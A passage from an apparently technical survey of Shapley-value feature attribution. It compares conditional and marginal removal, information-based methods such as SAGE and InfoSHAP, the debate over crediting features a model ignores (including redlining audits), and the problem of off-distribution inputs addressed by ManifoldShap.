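Other explanations measure the loss differently, for example on a single record. Covert and colleagues work out what the value function means in each case, and the table gives their results for classifiers, without additive constants. These results all require conditional removal. In the last two rows, $Z$ is an outcome drawn at random using the model's predicted probabilities, so if the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, $Z$ is "repays" in 90% of draws.

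| What $v(S)$ measures | What it equals | Needs an optimal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of $y$ for one record | The true probability $p(y \mid x_S)$ | Yes |
| Minus the loss on one record with known outcome $y$ | Pointwise mutual information, $\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)}$ | Yes |
| Minus the loss on one record, averaged over its possible outcomes | $-D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$ | Yes |
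| Minus the average loss over the population | Mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$ | Yes |
| Minus the loss on one record, with the model's full output as the target | $-D\big(p(Z \mid x) \parallel p(Z \mid x_S)\big)$ | No |
| The same, averaged over the population | Information about the model's output, $I(Z; X_S)$ | No |

The last two rows hold for any classifier because they don't depend on whether people actually repay. For an optimal model, $Z$ has the same distribution as $Y$, so information about the output is also information about the outcome. Covert and colleagues concede that real models are rarely optimal, and they treat real explanations as approximations of the quantities in the other rows. How good the approximation is remains disputed.

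Regression models usually minimize squared error, in which case the population version of $v(S)$ is the amount of variance in the outcome that the features in $S$ explain. Converting this variance exactly to bits requires further assumptions, such as Gaussian distributions.

Ordinary SHAP values belong in the first row, which contains no information quantity. They are averages of differences between conditional expectations. According to *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), the credits depend only on such expectations of the predictor. They are measured in probability for a classifier and in points for the loan model. The AND example shows how much they can differ from credits measured in bits. The next table gives the credit to $A$ for each of the four equally likely records, first for the predicted probability of $Y = 1$ and then for pointwise mutual information.

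| Record | Credit to $A$ for the prediction | Credit to $A$ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 1$, $B = 1$ | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| $A = 1$, $B = 0$ | 0.125 | −0.292 |
| $A = 0$, $B = 1$ | −0.375 | 0.708 |
| $A = 0$, $B = 0$ | −0.125 | 0.208 |
| Average | 0 | 0.406 |

In the third record, $A = 0$ lowers the predicted probability, so its credit for the prediction is negative. But it is also very informative, because it establishes that $Y$ is 0. In the second record, $A = 1$ raises the prediction and gets a positive credit, but its information is negative because it makes the wrong outcome more likely. The information averages 0.406 bits, the same value as before. The prediction credits average zero, as they always do under conditional removal, so people who rank features with SHAP usually average the absolute values instead.

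Because $A$ and $B$ are independent, marginal removal would also give both columns. The removal rule and the quantity to explain are therefore separate choices. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) explicitly treats them separately. It combines conditional, marginal and causal-graph removal with several measures, including the expected value, entropy and variance, applied to the model's output or its loss. In Basu's version of the loss, the true outcome is also a player and receives credit, so one can see when an unusual outcome, rather than any feature, caused a large error.

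### SAGE: information across a whole dataset

The best-known method that treats removal as a loss of information is SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert and colleagues introduced in their paper on additive importance measures. It gives each feature one credit for the whole dataset. Its value function is the one in the fourth row of the table, measured relative to the loss of a model that always predicts the average. The credits add up to the total reduction in loss, and each equals the average of that feature's per-record credits, as in the AND example.

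Because the definition uses conditional removal, features that determine each other exactly, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, always get equal credit. For the same reason, a feature can get credit even if the model doesn't use it, a point that *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats. Under any removal rule, rescaling a feature, for example by replacing gene counts with their logarithms, doesn't change any feature's credit as long as the model undoes the rescaling.

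To compute the credits, the SAGE algorithm picks a record and a random order of the features, reveals them one at a time and measures how much the loss falls at each step. It has to fill in the absent features, and Covert and colleagues drew them from their marginal distribution, as Lundberg and Lee had done for SHAP. They regard this as an approximation that future work should make unnecessary. With marginal sampling, the credits also no longer correspond to mutual information. If the loan model's percentages are exactly right, the two removal rules give the following values, in bits.

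| | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss with only the job known | 0.416 | 0.398 |
| Fall in loss with only the home known | 0.240 | 0.134 |
| Fall in loss with both known | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Credit to the job | 0.312 | 0.356 |
| Credit to the home | 0.136 | 0.092 |

Home ownership carries 0.240 bits of information about repayment, but the value measured with marginal removal is only 0.134 bits. The difference of about 0.11 bits arises because the prediction after marginal removal is 60% for a group of whom 78% repay. Marginal removal therefore makes the predictions suboptimal even though the model is optimal. Covert and colleagues say in a supplement that the marginal version is less aligned with each feature's information value.

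SAGE was tested on five datasets by retraining models on random subsets of the features (5,000 subsets for most datasets and 1,500 for handwritten digit images) and checking whether subsets with a higher total credit produced better models. This is a fair test for the information reading, because a retrained model can use whatever its features reveal. The correlation between total credit and model performance was 0.994 for bank marketing data and 0.487 for the digits. Permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and record how much worse the model gets, reached 0.992 and 0.486. On breast cancer data, scoring each gene by its predictive power alone did slightly better than SAGE, at 0.872 against 0.861. SAGE was at or near the top on every dataset, but the margins were small. The experiments used marginal draws, so they are not evidence that conditional removal works better.

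SAGE can also locate faults in the data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a test set from the bank data, the model became less accurate and the month's credit fell well below its usual value.

### InfoSHAP: explaining uncertainty

A model that predicts only an average gives no measure of how far off the prediction might be. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) considers an outcome that is normally distributed with mean $X_1$ and standard deviation $X_2$, where the two features are independent. The best prediction of the average is $X_1$, so ordinary SHAP gives $X_1$ all the credit and $X_2$ none, even though $X_2$ determines how wide the error bars should be.

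Their method, known as InfoSHAP, assigns credit for uncertainty. They study several value functions, which divide different totals:

| Value function $v(S)$ | What the credits add up to |
|---|---|
| $-D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$ | $D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y)\big)$ |
| $-H(Y \mid x_S)$ | $H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)$ |
| $E\big[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$ | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X)$ |

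The first value function also appeared in the earlier table. Replacing its divergence with a cross-entropy gives the same credits, since the two differ only by a constant. The second value function uses the entropy of $Y$ given the particular values $x_S$, without averaging over all possible values. This entropy can rise as we learn more. In the AND example, learning that $A$ is 1 raises the entropy of $Y$ from 0.811 bits to 1 bit.

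For the first two value functions, Watson and colleagues prove that a feature adds nothing to $S$ at any record exactly when it is independent of the outcome given $X_S$. In ordinary SHAP, this independence implies that the feature adds nothing, but a feature such as $X_2$ above can add nothing and still be informative.

In their experiments, however, they use the third value function, which measures the uncertainty that we expect to remain once all the features are known. In the AND example, $A$ and $B$ together determine $Y$, so no uncertainty remains and both features get zero credit for every record, whereas the second value function distributes 0.811 bits at every record. The InfoSHAP credits that people compute in practice therefore explain why an outcome is harder or easier to predict than usual from a complete record, not how much the features reveal about it. The third value function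 is much easier to compute because it needs an estimate of uncertainty only for complete records, while the second needs the distribution of the outcome for every subset of features.

In one experiment, Watson and colleagues generated data with ten independent features. Five affected only the average of the outcome, and the other five affected only its variance. They trained one model to predict the average and another to predict the variance. For each model, the credits of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. In another experiment, they used four public datasets and added a little noise to one feature in the test data of each. That feature's credits became large.

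Watson and colleagues leave the choice of removal rule to the user. They compared several ways of filling in absent features, using simulated data with four correlated Gaussian features. They found, predictably in their view, that methods that accounted for the correlations tended to come closer to the correct credits. But the correct credits were defined by conditional removal, so the comparison can't show which rule to choose, and neither can the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues.

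### Several outcomes at once

Many models predict several outcomes together, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. A feature can then affect how uncertain each outcome is, or how closely they move together. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend InfoSHAP to this case with three kinds of value function, all built on its third one:

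- Marginal: the entropy of each outcome $Y_t$ on its own.
- Sequential: the entropy that is left in $Y_t$ once the earlier outcomes are known.
- Joint: the entropy of all the outcomes together.

The joint entropy of several variables is the entropy of the first, plus the entropy left in the second given the first, and so on. Shapley credits are additive, so a feature's credit for the joint entropy is the sum of its credits for these terms. The marginal entropies usually add up to more than the joint entropy because they include shared information more than once, and the excess is called the total correlation. For two Gaussian outcomes with a correlation of 0.92, it is $-\tfrac12 \log_2(1 - 0.92^2)$, or about 1.35 bits. A feature's credit for the total correlation is the sum of its credits for the marginal entropies minus its credit for the joint entropy.

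Koenen and colleagues checked this on a simulated forecast of four outcomes. One of the four features controlled only the correlation between outcomes. For a record with a correlation of about 0.92, this feature got zero marginal credit but the largest negative sequential credits, because strong correlation makes each outcome easier to predict from the earlier ones. A feature that changed only the average forecast got zero credit at every level.

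They also trained a model to predict bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the uncertainty of the forecast as a whole but strongly increased the dependence between the blocks. This matters when planning for the whole day, because errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling out.

The final comparison was between two models that forecast electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos. Their average errors were nearly the same, 0.127 and 0.13, but dependence between outcomes accounted for a much larger share of the credits for Chronos than for DeepAR. The exact share for Chronos is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropies gave substantially different results for it, though they agreed closely for DeepAR.

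## Whether a feature the model does not use can deserve credit

Under the information reading, a feature can earn credit for what it reveals about other features, even if the model never uses it. Many researchers regard this as a mistake, and Sundararajan and Najmi rule it out with an axiom, the model dummy property. They call feature $i$ a dummy if

$$f(x_i, x_{N \setminus i}) = f(x_i', x_{N \setminus i})$$

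for any two values $x_i$ and $x_i'$ and every setting $x_{N \setminus i}$ of the other features. Every dummy must get zero credit. Merrick and Taly have the same requirement under the name "Insensitivity".

Marginal removal always gives zero credit to a feature the model does not use. Suppose the model ignores feature $i$. When $i$ joins the known features $S$ and the features in $R$ are still absent, the value goes from $E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)]$ to $E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)]$. Replacing feature $i$'s random value with its actual value makes no difference to $f$, and $X_R$ has the same distribution as before. So $i$ adds nothing to any set, and its credit is zero. Merrick and Taly prove this for absent features drawn from any fixed population, including a single baseline.

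Under conditional removal, the model still does not use $x_i$, but conditioning on $x_i$ can change the probabilities of the values in $X_R$. If the model uses those values, its expected output changes and $i$ gets a share of the credit.

Giving credit to a feature the model ignores doesn't contradict Shapley's dummy axiom. The axiom is about the value function $v$, and an ignored feature changes $v$ if it shifts the conditional average. The model dummy property is an additional requirement about the model $f$ and must be justified separately.

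*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a weaker version, which requires zero credit only if neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data changes with the feature. Conditional removal satisfies this version, because a feature that doesn't affect the density is independent of the others. But the condition is very narrow, and a normally distributed feature fails it even when it is unrelated to anything else.

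### A correlated pair

For example, a model could return feature $A$ and ignore feature $B$. The features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Both equal 1 in the record being explained.

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with only $A$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only $B$ known | 0 | 0.8 |
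| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to $A$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Credit to $B$ | 0 | 0.4 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Someone who knows that $B$ is 1 expects $A$ to be 0.8, and therefore expects an output of 0.8.

For general values $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, the expected value of $A$ given $B = b$ is $\rho b$. Conditional removal then gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_B &= \tfrac12(\rho b - 0) + \tfrac12(a - a) = \tfrac12\,\rho b, \\
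\phi_A &= \tfrac12(a - 0) + \tfrac12(a - \rho b) = a - \tfrac12\,\rho b.
\end{aligned}
$$

$B$'s credit is $\rho b/2$, half the correlation times $B$'s value. When the correlation is 1, this is half the output, as in the copied-bit example. For features that aren't normally distributed, *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a paper on testing models for unequal treatment, has the same formula with the average of $A$ given $b$ in place of $\rho b$.

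$B$'s credit under conditional removal doesn't depend on the value of $A$, so $B$ can receive credit even when the output is average. Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The output is 0, which is its average, so the credits must sum to 0. Marginal removal gives both features 0, while conditional removal gives $B$ a credit of 0.4 and $A$ a credit of −0.4. The conditional credits make sense as a description of what someone learns. If they learn $B$ first, the expected output rises to 0.8, and learning $A$ then brings it back down to 0. But the credits are wrong as a description of what the model did, because it only returned the value of $A$, which was average.

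### The case for zero credit

Merrick and Taly consider a variant of the moving company's hiring program that hires every man and no women. Nine of the ten applicants are men, so the average outcome is 0.9, and the outcome for a man who lifts well is 0.1 higher. Marginal removal credits his gender with the full 0.1. Conditional removal credits 0.05 to gender and 0.05 to lifting, because every good lifter among these applicants is a man. The program uses only gender, but conditional removal makes lifting look equally important. Merrick and Taly call this misleading from a fairness perspective.

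Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error. Suppose a rule forbids using some feature in a model, and the model does not use it. A conditional explanation may still give the feature large credit, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

A linear model based on data from 442 patients predicted the progression of diabetes from three of ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal also credited the other seven, which the model did not use. Some of that credit may be due to the small sample, because the conditional averages were estimated from patients with matching values, and few patients match on several measurements.

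The argument comes down to three premises:

1. An explanation of an output should describe how the model computed it.
2. Giving a feature credit therefore implies that the output depends on the feature's value.
3. The output of a model that ignores a feature does not depend on that feature's value.

It follows that an ignored feature should get no credit.

### The case for positive credit

Redlining is the standard example in favor of crediting a feature the model does not use. A lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses the zip code, which in a segregated city is closely related to race. An audit that changes only the race entry finds no influence. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) consider such an audit insufficient because race still affects the outcome through the zip code.

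Their method doesn't use Shapley values. To measure the influence of race, they alter the other features as little as needed to give each one the same distribution in every racial group. They then run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and record how much accuracy it loses. Since they alter the features one at a time, a combination of features could still reveal race.

Adler and colleagues tested their removal method on 6,000 artificial records in two classes. Feature A was the row number $i$, which determined the class, B was $2i$, C was $-i$, and two other features were random and constant. A decision tree trained on these records used only A and was always right. Removing A lowered its accuracy to 50%, and removing B or C lowered it to 53%. With an earlier method, which randomizes features in place, removing B or C did not lower accuracy. Adler and colleagues consider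 their own result a success because B and C are perfect proxies for A.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), three of whom had also worked on the auditing paper, made the link to Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They call the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and point out that conditional removal fits the audit's principle of judging a feature's information by how well the other features predict it. But they don't endorse conditional removal, and they find serious problems with both removal rules. The audit and conditional removal also produce different amounts. The audit assigns B and C nearly all of A's influence, while conditional removal would give each of the three a third of the credit.

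This argument can also be put as premises:

1. An explanation should identify the information that an output reflects, however it got there.
2. If a model uses one feature and a second feature is a proxy for it, the output reflects information that the proxy carries.
3. Credit should measure how much of that information a feature carries.

On these premises, a proxy deserves credit even if the model never reads it.

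### Where the two arguments part

Both sides agree on the facts. In the correlated pair, they accept that changing $B$ leaves the output at 1 and that learning $B$ raises the best guess from 0 to 0.8. They start from different premises about whether an explanation should describe the model's computation or the information in its output, and no test of the model can settle that disagreement.

Redlining makes the case for positive credit look stronger than it is, because race helped determine where people could live and it is natural to say that race influenced the loan decision through the zip code. Neither the audit nor conditional removal checks for such a history, so both would treat a feature that merely happened to correlate with the zip code in the same way as race. In the artificial records, B and C are rescaled copies of the row number and have no effect on A.

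Supporters of zero credit can still check for redlining. They can see from marginal credits that the lender relies on the zip code, and then test separately whether the zip code is a proxy for race. Adler and colleagues discuss a two-step audit of this kind, which Datta and colleagues ran on census data about income. Marital status and relationship status, both proxies for sex, ranked first and third for influence, while sex ranked ninth. Adler and colleagues object that the ranking doesn't account for the influence that these features share. The objection is fair if the auditor wants one number for sex, but the two steps do show which proxies the model uses.

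### Zero coefficients in regression

Statisticians had this argument long before SHAP. They wanted to divide a regression's $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that it explains, among its regressors (input variables). In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the regressors one at a time and averaging each one's gain in $R^2$ over all orders. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that the three had implicitly proposed Shapley values.

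Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, discusses the requirement, called exclusion, that a regressor with a coefficient of zero should get a share of zero. The 1980 method violates it when regressors are correlated. Suppose the outcome is $A$ plus random noise, with $A$ and $B$ as in the correlated pair. $B$ has a coefficient of zero, but on its own it explains 0.64 units of variance, the square of its 0.8 correlation with $A$. It adds nothing once $A$ is in the regression. $B$ gets the average of these two contributions, 0.32 of the 1 unit that the regression explains, and $A$ gets 0.68. Refitting a regression on fewer jointly normal regressors gives the same predictions as conditional removal, so this is the same disagreement, about variance instead of a single prediction.

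The statistician Barry Feldman insisted on exclusion because he considered a regressor with a zero coefficient "spurious". In 2005 he proposed keeping the value function but replacing Shapley's equal weighting of the orders with an unequal one. Orders in which a zero-coefficient regressor comes before a useful one get no weight, so $B$ gets 0 and $A$ gets the full unit. People debating marginal and conditional removal tend to overlook the option of changing the weights.

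Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction, since a regressor with a zero coefficient contributes nothing useful when the others are available. She rejects it for causal questions. Suppose $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_2$ and $X_3$. Its coefficient is zero in a regression with all three, but changing $X_1$ would change the outcome, and a share of zero would hide this. If $X_1$ is instead a consequence of $X_2$, zero is reasonable. Both causal structures can produce the same regression equation, so we can't tell from the coefficients which one is true.

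Her objection concerns influence on an outcome in the world, while the model dummy property concerns a program's output, so one can consistently reject exclusion and accept the dummy property. Her objection doesn't support conditional removal either, because conditional removal gives $B$ the same 0.4 whether $B$ causes $A$ or $A$ causes $B$. In a later review, *Variable importance in regression models*, Grömping (2015) describes exclusion as natural for people who judge a regressor by what it adds to all the others. She concludes that the measures still lack a convincing theoretical basis.

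Engineers who study computer simulations also ran into this problem and called it "Shapley's joke". They often want to know which uncertain inputs they can hold constant without affecting the output. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, point out that Shapley values can't fully answer this question, because an input that doesn't appear in the simulation's equations can get a substantial share of the variance. They extend Feldman's approach to nonlinear models so that such inputs get zero. The case for zero credit is very strong here, because engineers want to know whether changing an input matters.

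### Body mass index and mortality

In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues compared the two rules on a feature they had deliberately left out of a model. They trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years, using data collected from 25,535 people in a US health survey between 1999 and 2014. The model received age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. They then included BMI among the features when they explained the model's predictions.

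Under marginal removal, BMI got exactly zero credit for every person. Under conditional removal, its credit varied from person to person, and the other features were relatively less important than when the explanation covered only the model's four inputs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to BMI's correlation with those inputs.

Both results follow from BMI having a coefficient of zero and being correlated with the model's inputs. The more useful finding is that conditional credits depend on which features the analyst lists. For the same model, $A$ in the correlated pair gets 1 if it is listed alone and 0.6 if $B$ is listed too. Anyone who reports conditional credits therefore needs to justify the list, including any features the model never receives.

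### Whether credit to an excluded feature detects bias

Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional removal could help detect bias, because a model may depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies for such a feature.

In a small redlining example, a bank approves everyone from the north of a city and refuses everyone from the south. Applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size. 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second live in the north, so half of all applicants get a loan. For an applicant from the second group who lives in the south, the outcome is 0.5 below average. Marginal removal assigns all of this difference to the district, while conditional removal assigns −0.35 to the district and −0.15 to the group.

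The −0.15 is half the difference between the second group's approval rate, 20%, and the overall rate, 50%. If the model uses only one feature, the credit for a feature it does not use is always half of such a difference. If the model uses more features, the credit also includes differences among applicants who match on some of them, and those differences disappear once the applicants match on everything the model uses. An auditor could see the disparity more easily by comparing the two groups' approval rates, 80% and 20%, than by computing Shapley values.

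The group's credit depends on what the model does as well as on correlations in the data. If the bank decided by a feature unrelated to ethnicity, the group's credit would be zero, however segregated the city was. But the credit doesn't show that the disparity is unfair. If the bank used "repaid the last loan" instead of "lives in the north" and the percentages stayed the same, the group's credit would still be −0.15, though many people would find that policy much easier to defend. Ferrara (2026) makes the same point about common fairness measures in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, noting that a model's output may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education.

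Zero credit doesn't rule out unequal outcomes between groups either. In an example from *Beyond Demographic Parity*, the model's output rises with $X_1$, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The excluded sensitive feature is $X_1^2$, so one group has the value 1 and the other has the value 4. Both groups have the same average output, so the sensitive feature gets zero credit under both removal rules. But if the output is $X_1$ itself and a bank approves everyone above 1.5, half of the group with $X_1^2 = 4$ gets a loan and nobody in the other group does.

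The paper proposes examining the credits of all the other features together. A second model predicts each person's group from these credits, and if its predictions are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. In a simulation with 10,000 records, one input was correlated with group membership. When this input helped determine the outcome, the second model's accuracy rose with the correlation. When the input was irrelevant, the accuracy stayed near chance, whereas a classifier given the raw inputs falsely indicated a difference in treatment. The method works with either removal rule, but it would also flag the bank that relies on repayment records.

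Ferrara separates these cases by testing whether the ranking of applicants still depends on the group after accounting for task-relevant features. If the auditor accepts the district as relevant, such a test finds no disparity at the redlining bank, because applicants from the same district all get the same decision. Otherwise, it finds a large disparity.

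## Objections to the intervention reading: inputs that never occur

Marginal removal gives zero credit to a feature the model ignores because it keeps the known values and fills in the removed features with values from unrelated records. When features depend on each other, many of these combinations are off-distribution inputs, which never or almost never occur in the data. The credits then depend on the model's outputs for these inputs.

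Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a three-feature model in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal and $X_3$ is their product. Take the record (2, 1, 2). To compute $v(\{1,2\})$, marginal removal keeps the 2 and the 1 and takes the third value from another record, say −0.5. The model then receives (2, 1, −0.5), although the third number should be 2. The same happens for every set of known features except the empty set and the full set. Kumar and colleagues object that a model learns little about such inputs in training. Its outputs for them may have no bearing on a real record, but they still change the explanation.

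Marginal removal can give very different credits to the features of two programs that return the same output for every real record. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean zero, and that $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ in every real record. One program returns $x_3$, and the other multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. For the record (2, 1, 2), the three features get credits of 0, 0 and 2 in the first program, and 1, 1 and 0 in the second.

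Marginal removal can also create unlikely inputs when features are correlated but not bound by an exact rule like this one. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, about 35% of the pairs that marginal removal creates lie outside the region that contains 99% of the data. In the loan example, though, all four combinations of job and home occur, and the rarest make up 10% of applicants each. Marginal removal changes the weight of each combination but creates no new ones, so the objection has little force there.

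### What models do away from the data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time. They note that in data that include gender and pregnancy, this shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and features 1 and 2 had a correlation of about 0.9. Linear models, small neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees) were each trained on 2,000 records. In the forests and networks, features 1 and 2 ranked above the three others with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct for the linear models, and for all the models when features 1 and 2 were independent.

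Hooker and Mentch used a smaller simulation to trace the errors to extrapolation. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise. The other feature, $x_2$, was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect on the outcome. Shuffling moves many records into the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which has almost no training data. A decision tree predicts there by averaging the outcomes of the training records in the same rectangle, which has to extend from the corner back to the data. In some trees the rectangle reaches records where both features are high, and in others records where both are low. The forest's output in the corner therefore depends on $x_2$, although the outcome doesn't. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data differed more the further an input was from the data.

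These experiments didn't use Shapley values, but they also covered partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output with one feature set to the same value in every record. This average equals $v(\{j\})$ under marginal removal. For neural networks, the plots varied more from run to run when the features were correlated.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, report an extreme case with SHAP. They trained a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to predict Boston house prices, which average 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP gave the local tax rate a credit of 448. The credits must add up to the predicted price minus the average, about −16.5, so the other features' credits totaled about −464.5. One of the predictions used to compute these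 credits was a price of −1000.

The effect was small for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data, so the damage depends heavily on the model. Test accuracy did not indicate the problem, because the regression was the most accurate of the three models.

### Models that agree on every real record

In the copied-bit example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Compare its model, $x_1$, with

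$$g = x_1 + 4x_1(1 - x_2).$$

The additional term is zero unless $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, which never happens. The two models therefore agree on every real record, and a third model that returns $x_2$ agrees with them too. The results for the input $(1, 1)$ are as follows.

| | Model $x_1$ | Model $g$ | Model $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
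| Marginal $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal credits to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0 | 1.5 and −1 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional credits to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The 3 in the second row is the average of $g(1,1) = 1$ and $g(1,0) = 5$. The impossible input $(1,0)$ triples the credit of $x_1$ and gives $x_2$ a credit of −1. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ get opposite marginal credits, although their outputs are the same on real records. Conditional removal never uses the impossible inputs, so it gives all three models the same credits.

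The objection is that marginal credit depends on how a model behaves on inputs that never occur in the data. Two models can both be perfectly accurate for everyone in the population and still get different credits, so we can't use better test results on that population to work out which credits to expect from a good model.

The problem remains if the combination is rare instead of impossible. Suppose one record in a thousand is $(1, 0)$ and one in a thousand is $(0, 1)$. The models $x_1$ and $g$ then differ on 0.1% of records. For the input $(1, 1)$, the marginal credits for $g$ are 1.498 and −1.002, almost the same as before, and those for the model $x_1$ are still 0.5 and 0. The conditional credits are 0.253 and 0.243 for $g$, and 0.251 and 0.249 for the model $x_1$.

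In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove a general version. They measure the distance between two models by their average squared difference over the real distribution of records. If this distance is small, the conditional credits are also close on average, but the marginal credits can be far apart. If some inputs are impossible, the marginal credits may not be well defined, because models at distance zero can have different credits. They point out that this matters when a firm regularly retrains its model, because the explanations might change a lot while the predictions hardly change.

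*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ fit the data equally well, so a stable ranking has to be the same for both. But a faithful ranking has to put $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, and a complete ranking has to rank one feature above the other. Marginal removal produces rankings that aren't stable, while conditional removal ranks the features as tied, which isn't faithful to the model.

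Dependence on untested behavior also means that explanations of this kind can be made to misrepresent a model.

### When untested behavior matters

Janzing and colleagues want to explain a program, which suggests a reply. The program $g$ does return 5 for the input $(1, 0)$. It uses $x_2$, and an explanation that treated it like the model $x_1$ would hide this. On this view, the program's behavior includes what it does on inputs that never occur in the data.

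The reply is convincing when the untested inputs might eventually occur. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two thermometers in the same machine, which agree until one breaks. If the second thermometer fails, the model $x_2$ will go wrong and the model $x_1$ will keep working. Their marginal credits differ for this reason, while their conditional credits are identical. A programmer looking for bugs is in a similar position, since a typing error or a badly merged database can produce almost any combination of values.

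Even then, the credits are crude. When only $x_1$ is known, marginal removal gives $(1, 0)$ half the weight because $x_2$ is 0 in half of all records, although far fewer than half of the thermometers are likely to fail. An analyst who knows how the data will shift should draw the absent features from the shifted population. A programmer would learn more from seeing the output of 5 directly than from credits of 1.5 and −1, which mix that output with ordinary ones.

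The reply fails when the question is only about real cases. If $g$ scores a person with the record $(1, 1)$, a credit of −1 suggests that she lost a point because her $x_2$ was 1. But nobody with $x_1 = 1$ has ever had $x_2 = 0$, so nobody in her position has kept that point. The reply also fails when the software computes one feature from others, as it might for the product $X_3$, because the impossible combinations then can't reach the model. The model's outputs for impossible combinations are even less useful to a scientist studying the population, since they may depend mostly on the choice of learning algorithm.

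Users may not notice that an explanation depends on impossible records, because it can still be easy to read. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares several versions of Shapley values and reports that analysts rated the version that draws each absent feature separately as the clearest. That version breaks even more of the links between features than marginal removal does.

### Restricting interventions to plausible inputs

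Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose to keep the intervention but ignore implausible inputs. Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked with Janzing on the case for marginal removal, so the objection has persuaded some of that rule's own defenders. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big],$$

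where $Z$ is a region of plausible inputs. If the intervention acts on the program's inputs, as in marginal removal, the method amounts to filling in the absent features as usual, discarding every combination outside $Z$, and averaging the model's output over the rest. The analyst can define $Z$ as all inputs above some probability density, or as the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data.

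Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do elsewhere. Marginal removal has no such guarantee. Neither does conditional removal if some real records lie outside $Z$, because it still uses the model's outputs for those records. Among the ways of filling in features that have this guarantee, ManifoldShap stays as close as possible to the original intervention in total variation distance.

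A test of the method used two features with a correlation of 0.85. One model returned $x_1$ everywhere. Another returned $x_1$ inside a region containing 99.9% of the data and $x_1 + 5x_2$ outside it. The table gives the share of 500 records for which $x_2$ got more credit than $x_1$ in absolute value.

| | Model $x_1$ | Model altered outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted intervention | 0% | more than 50% |
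| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

With conditional removal, the share was above 30% even for the unaltered model. ManifoldShap is therefore much less sensitive to the alteration, but it sometimes gives more credit to a feature that the model ignores. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, which the size of $Z$ controls. A larger $Z$ brings the credits closer to those of the unrestricted intervention but makes them less robust.

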